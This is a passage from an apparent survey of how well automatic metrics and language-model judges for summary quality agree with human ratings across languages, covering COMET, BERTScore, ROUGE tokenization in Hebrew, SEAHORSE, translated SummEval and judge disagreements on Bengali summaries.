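The metrics' correlations with human ratings are mostly higher outside English, partly because the English raters agreed with each other least. If any two raters correlate at r and make independent errors, one rater should correlate with the average of two others at r√(2/(1 + r)), and a perfect metric should correlate with the average of all three at √(3r/(1 + 2r)). On focus, one English rater correlated with the average of the others at 0.47, which gives an r of 0.39 and a correlation of 0.81 for a perfect metric. A perfect metric would reach 0.94 in German and 0.88 in Russian. BERTScore comes close to this limit in German, at 0.90, but not in English or Russian, so noisy ratings explain only part of the difference. The articles also come from different collections, and the French, Russian and Spanish summaries generally had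 low focus and coverage.

In German, human ratings of focus and coverage correlate at 0.89. Any metric that predicts one will also predict the other, so the German result is weak evidence of whether BERTScore can distinguish a digression from an omission. None of the eight languages has a faithfulness rating, because the raters compared the summaries with references and never saw the articles.

### COMET on five of the same languages

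Krubiński and Pecina tested COMET and COMET-QE on the German, Spanish, Turkish, French and Russian parts of these data. Each language has only 270 summaries from two systems. Two systems are too few for a system-level correlation, so the results are again Pearson correlations for single summaries.

| Language | COMET, focus | COMET-QE, focus | COMET, coverage | COMET-QE, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
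| German | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Turkish | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| French | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Russian | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

In all ten comparisons, COMET correlates better with the human ratings than COMET-QE but worse than ROUGE-1 and BERTScore. The test favors metrics that use references, since the raters were judging how well each summary matched one. COMET-QE scores a summary using only the article, without information about which of the article's facts the reference includes. Its low correlations are therefore weak evidence about how well it scores a summary against the source, and no evidence about hallucination.

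COMET's worse performance than ROUGE-1 is harder to explain, because COMET does use the reference. One possible reason is that it also compares the summary with the much longer article, which these raters ignored. Krubiński and Pecina consider the dataset too small to determine whether COMET is useful for evaluating single summaries in other languages.

### When the words themselves change form

*Beyond N-Grams* tested metrics on eight languages chosen for how they build words. In isolating languages (Chinese and Yoruba), a word is usually a single unit of meaning. In agglutinative languages (Turkish and Japanese), words join several units with clear boundaries between them. Low fusional languages (Spanish and Ukrainian) fuse some units; the ending of Spanish *habló*, for example, marks both the past tense and the third person. High fusional languages (Arabic and Hebrew) fuse more.

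For each language, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro summarized 400 news articles. Raters read the article and scored each summary from 1 to 4 for coherence and for completeness, which means how well it captures the main ideas. The study reports about 20,000 annotations, although its counts by language add up to 11,500. The larger figure may include the coherence and completeness ratings as separate annotations.

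Pooling the languages within each of the four groups gave Pearson correlations with completeness of 0.16 to 0.24 for COMET and −0.03 to 0.21 for two versions of BERTScore. The correlations for ROUGE-1 were 0.08 to 0.15 in the first three groups and −0.20 for Arabic and Hebrew. The correlations for individual languages show a different pattern.

| Language | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore, multilingual BERT | BERTScore, single-language BERT | COMET | Gemini as judge |
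|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Yoruba | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Japanese | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Turkish | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Ukrainian | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Arabic | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Hebrew | −0.23 | −0.07 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

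COMET is the best of these five in four languages, not in all of them, and the negative result for ROUGE-1 comes entirely from Hebrew. The −0.03 for BERTScore is the pooled figure for Spanish and Ukrainian with single-language models, yet the correlations are 0.17 and 0.15 when each language is taken alone. Two positive correlations can turn negative when the data are pooled only if the two languages have different average scores. That is likely here, because each language has its own BERT model and each model has its own usual range of scores. (For Ukrainian and Yoruba, the study lists multilingual BERT in place of a single-language model.)

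ROUGE handles fused words poorly because it normally treats anything between two spaces as one word. In Hebrew, "bridge" is *gesher*, "the bridge" is *hagesher* and "to the bridge" is *lagesher*, so a summary and a reference can both mention the bridge without sharing a word. A tokenizer that splits words into smaller pieces can separate *gesher* from its prefix, so that the summary and reference match on it. With multilingual BERT's tokenizer, the correlation of ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest shared sequence of words, rose from −0.21 to 0.49 in Hebrew. A Hebrew tokenizer gave 0.47. Reducing every word to its dictionary form similarly raised BLEU's correlation for Arabic and Hebrew together from −0.10 to 0.40.

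Missed matches can explain a correlation near zero, but not a negative one. A negative correlation means the summaries that people preferred must have shared fewer exact words with the references. Arabic fuses words in much the same way, yet ROUGE-L's correlation there was 0.10 with the original tokenizer and only 0.12 to 0.17 with the others. Something about the Hebrew summaries or references probably also contributed, but the study doesn't identify it. A team working in Hebrew should still change the tokenizer before using ROUGE, since that made far more difference than switching to COMET.

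### What "completeness" covers in that study

These correlations can't show whether COMET detects hallucination, because the researchers ran COMET without the article and collected no separate rating of faithfulness. Raters had shown almost no agreement in an earlier attempt to use SummEval's four criteria.

The completeness ratings also mix several faults. To spread out the scores, the researchers damaged a third of the summaries. They tried to lower completeness by swapping names and inserting a sentence from an unrelated article. In their examples, Britney Spears becomes a former president, and a summary about a new species of fish gains a sentence about a bakery giving away cake. The swapped name is a hallucination. The bakery sentence is irrelevant and unsupported by the source, but it doesn't change the summary's coverage, because the summary still reports the discovery of the fish.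 In the paper's limitations section, the researchers call the criterion "consistency".

This damage also affects some metrics more than others. If the software swaps two names within a summary, ROUGE-1 stays the same because the words are the same. Inserting a sentence lowers ROUGE-1 precision.

The Japanese results deserve the least weight. They rest on 188 annotations, and the researchers calculate that a reliable test needs about 400 samples per language. The researchers also say they found only one worker for Japanese, although they report agreement among raters for that language.

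In Koto and colleagues' tests, BERTScore with multilingual BERT had a correlation with coverage of 0.87 in Turkish, 0.79 in Chinese and 0.71 in Spanish. In *Beyond N-Grams*, the correlations with completeness in the same languages were 0.09, 0.10 and 0.16, so differences between the tests must account for most of the gap. Koto and colleagues' raters compared summaries with the same references that BERTScore used, while the raters in *Beyond N-Grams* used the article. The later summaries also came from stronger models. *Re-evaluating evaluation for multilingual summarization*, a small pilot study in English, Chinese and Indonesian, concludes that standard metrics fail outside English, even though BERTScore had done well in Chinese and Indonesian in Koto and colleagues' tests.

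### SBERT in Korean, and the gap for SUPERT

The main SBERT result outside English is the Korean test mentioned earlier, in which similarity to the reference correlated slightly better with relevance than with consistency. *Reference and Document Aware Semantic Evaluation Methods for Korean Language Summarization* also proposes averaging a summary's cosine similarity to the reference and its cosine similarity to the article.

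In the paper's main example, an article reports record viewing figures for a television drama. A false summary says the figures were the lowest and falling. It gets a higher ROUGE-1 score than a correct summary (0.78 against 0.71) but a lower combined score (0.44 against 0.56). In this chosen example, the combined score detected the reversed meaning despite the similar wording.

Half of the metric, the cosine between summary and article, seems to depend mostly on how much of the article the summary repeats, so copying raises the score. On the Korean test set, the cosine averaged 0.79 for the article's first three sentences, 0.64 for the first sentence alone, 0.55 for the human-written references and 0.46 for an abstractive model. The researchers also fine-tuned their SBERT on the internal representations of the summarizer they were evaluating, so the scores might not carry over to other systems.

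No published study appears to have tested SUPERT outside English. The closest study is probably *Towards Human-Free Automatic Quality Evaluation of German Summarization* (2021), which adapts BLANC, another metric that needs no references. SUPERT could run on multilingual embeddings without much change, but someone would first have to check that its rule of taking the opening sentences suits news writing in the new language.

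### SEAHORSE: separate labels and metrics trained on them

*SEAHORSE* has separate human answers on attribution and main ideas, which the two eight-language datasets lack. It covers German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and its summaries come from people and eight versions of language models. The raters were trained, full-time staff. Pairs of raters agreed on attribution in 68% of cases in Vietnamese and 81% in German.

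Raters found only 54% of the human-written reference summaries fully supported by their articles, compared with 69% of those by PaLM, a large language model, after training on the task. A metric that rewards similarity to such references will therefore sometimes reward unsupported content. When PaLM was instead prompted with a single example, it had the highest share of fully supported summaries, at 71%, but only 57% of its summaries captured the main ideas. It often copied from the article, and in 14% of its summaries the first fifth matched the beginning of the article exactly. Here too, copying was associated more with faithfulness than with relevance.

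For each question, the researchers trained a separate copy of mT5, a multilingual language model, as a metric. Each copy reads the article and the summary and predicts whether a rater would answer yes or no. These are the Pearson correlations on summaries held back from training.

| Method | Attribution | Main ideas | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L against the article | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
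| Multilingual entailment model | 0.43 | – | – |
| Trained metric, 1.2 billion parameters | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Trained metric, 13 billion parameters | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The trained metrics are clearly better than the alternatives in the table. The result for conciseness isn't evidence that they can detect irrelevant content, since that label also depends on attribution and main ideas. The researchers left out BERTScore, saying it needs a reference. But researchers working in English have often run it against the source, and these labels would be well suited to testing that version in other languages.

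The metrics also transferred to languages that were not in the SEAHORSE ratings they were trained on. On mFACE, a dataset of rated news summaries in 45 languages, the attribution metric had a correlation of 0.52 with the ratings, the same as a model trained on mFACE and well above the entailment model's 0.34. Its correlation was 0.50 on the five languages that both datasets share, so including the unfamiliar languages did not lower the result.

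Relevance transferred less well. The closest mFACE label is informativeness, for which raters judged whether the summary was a good one. The conciseness metric's correlation with this label was 0.50 on the five shared languages but 0.40 on all 45, where the model trained on mFACE reached 0.47. Conciseness and informativeness don't match exactly, so the drop may reflect differences in what raters in different languages expect of a good summary, as well as any weakness of the metric.

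### Translated ratings

Collecting ratings on this scale is expensive, and it is cheaper to translate an English dataset and keep its human scores. Braun, Vasilyev and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?*. They machine-translated all the rated SummEval articles, references and summaries into French, German, Italian, Spanish, Afrikaans, Hindi and Russian. They then compared each metric's correlation with the English ratings before and after translation.

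An ordinary significance test can't show that two correlations are equal, since it may fail to find a difference because the sample is small. Braun and colleagues instead used equivalence tests, which two correlations pass only if there is enough evidence to reject a difference larger than a chosen margin. After correction for the large number of tests, 31% of the comparisons passed with a margin of 0.05, but only 8% passed with a margin based on how much the correlation varied between experts. Fewer than 1% passed a second kind of test with the same expert-based margin. Most translated correlations may well be close to the originals, but the data can't establish this.

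Most of the comparisons that passed involved coherence or relevance, in languages closely related to English or French, and few involved consistency. One likely reason is that a small translation error can change whether a summary is faithful without changing which content it covers. If the software mistranslates "six months" in the good summary but not in the article, the summary contains a hallucination but keeps the perfect rating it received in English. The metrics also correlated less with consistency than with relevance in English, so there was a weaker correlation to preserve.

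Translation did less harm to comparisons between metrics. In some pairs, one metric was clearly better in English but not after translation. On average, though, the shifts were never large enough to reverse the order. The largest shift was for consistency in Hindi.

Krubiński and Pecina translated SummEval into the five languages of their test and used it to train a multilingual COMES, their version of COMET with a separate output for each criterion. Its consistency output had a correlation with focus of 0.00 to 0.10, compared with 0.09 to 0.31 for the version trained only on the English ratings. The relevance output's correlation with coverage, however, rose in four of the five languages, in Spanish from 0.09 to 0.25. Neither focus nor coverage measures faithfulness, so this isn't a direct test of the consistency output, but it fits Braun and colleagues' finding that translation preserves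 relevance better than consistency.

### Language models as judges outside English

Newer multilingual work mostly uses language models as judges, and several studies suggest that they judge faithfulness less well outside English. Min and colleagues collected separate labels for English and Chinese summaries. For all four judges they tested, the correlation with human scores of faithfulness was 0.06 to 0.14 lower in Chinese. GPT-4o's correlation, for example, was 0.61 in English and 0.52 in Chinese. For completeness, the correlation was 0.03 to 0.07 lower in Chinese for three of the judges, but Qwen 2.5's was higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.65 in English.

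The annotators agreed slightly more on the Chinese summaries than on the English ones, so noisier labels don't explain the drop in faithfulness. The Chinese articles are machine translations of the English ones, which people corrected only where a second model flagged a problem. The results may not hold for articles originally written in Chinese.

*Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (2025) covers seven languages, including Bengali, Telugu and Urdu, and finds that every judge did best in either English or German, which both have plenty of training data. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025) tests evaluators trained on synthetic summaries in several languages and likewise reports that a model judges faithfulness better in languages it handles well in general. These evaluators outperformed both English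 evaluators and methods based on machine translation.

Barnes, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Summarization Metrics for Spanish and Basque*, collected human judgements of 2,040 summaries to test both automatic scores and language-model judges. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) trains detectors to mark unsupported words in answers to questions in 30 European languages, but their performance on summaries is unknown.

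Similar scores across languages are easy to misread without human ratings. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), a language model judged summaries of text from screenshots in ten languages. Each summarizer's faithfulness score varied by at most 0.12 between languages, and all the hallucination scores lay between 9.95 and 10. The summaries may have been equally good in every language, or the judge may give nearly everything full marks and would therefore miss a real difference.

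*Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) shows how much the measured hallucination rate can depend on the judge. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same 1,000 summaries from BanSum, a Bengali dataset. GPT-5.2 found hallucinations in none of them, and Claude found them in 25.5%. Five people then checked 200 summaries, half of them cases where the judges had disagreed. This showed that GPT-5.2 was systematically too generous, giving high faithfulness scores even to summaries with minor factual errors.
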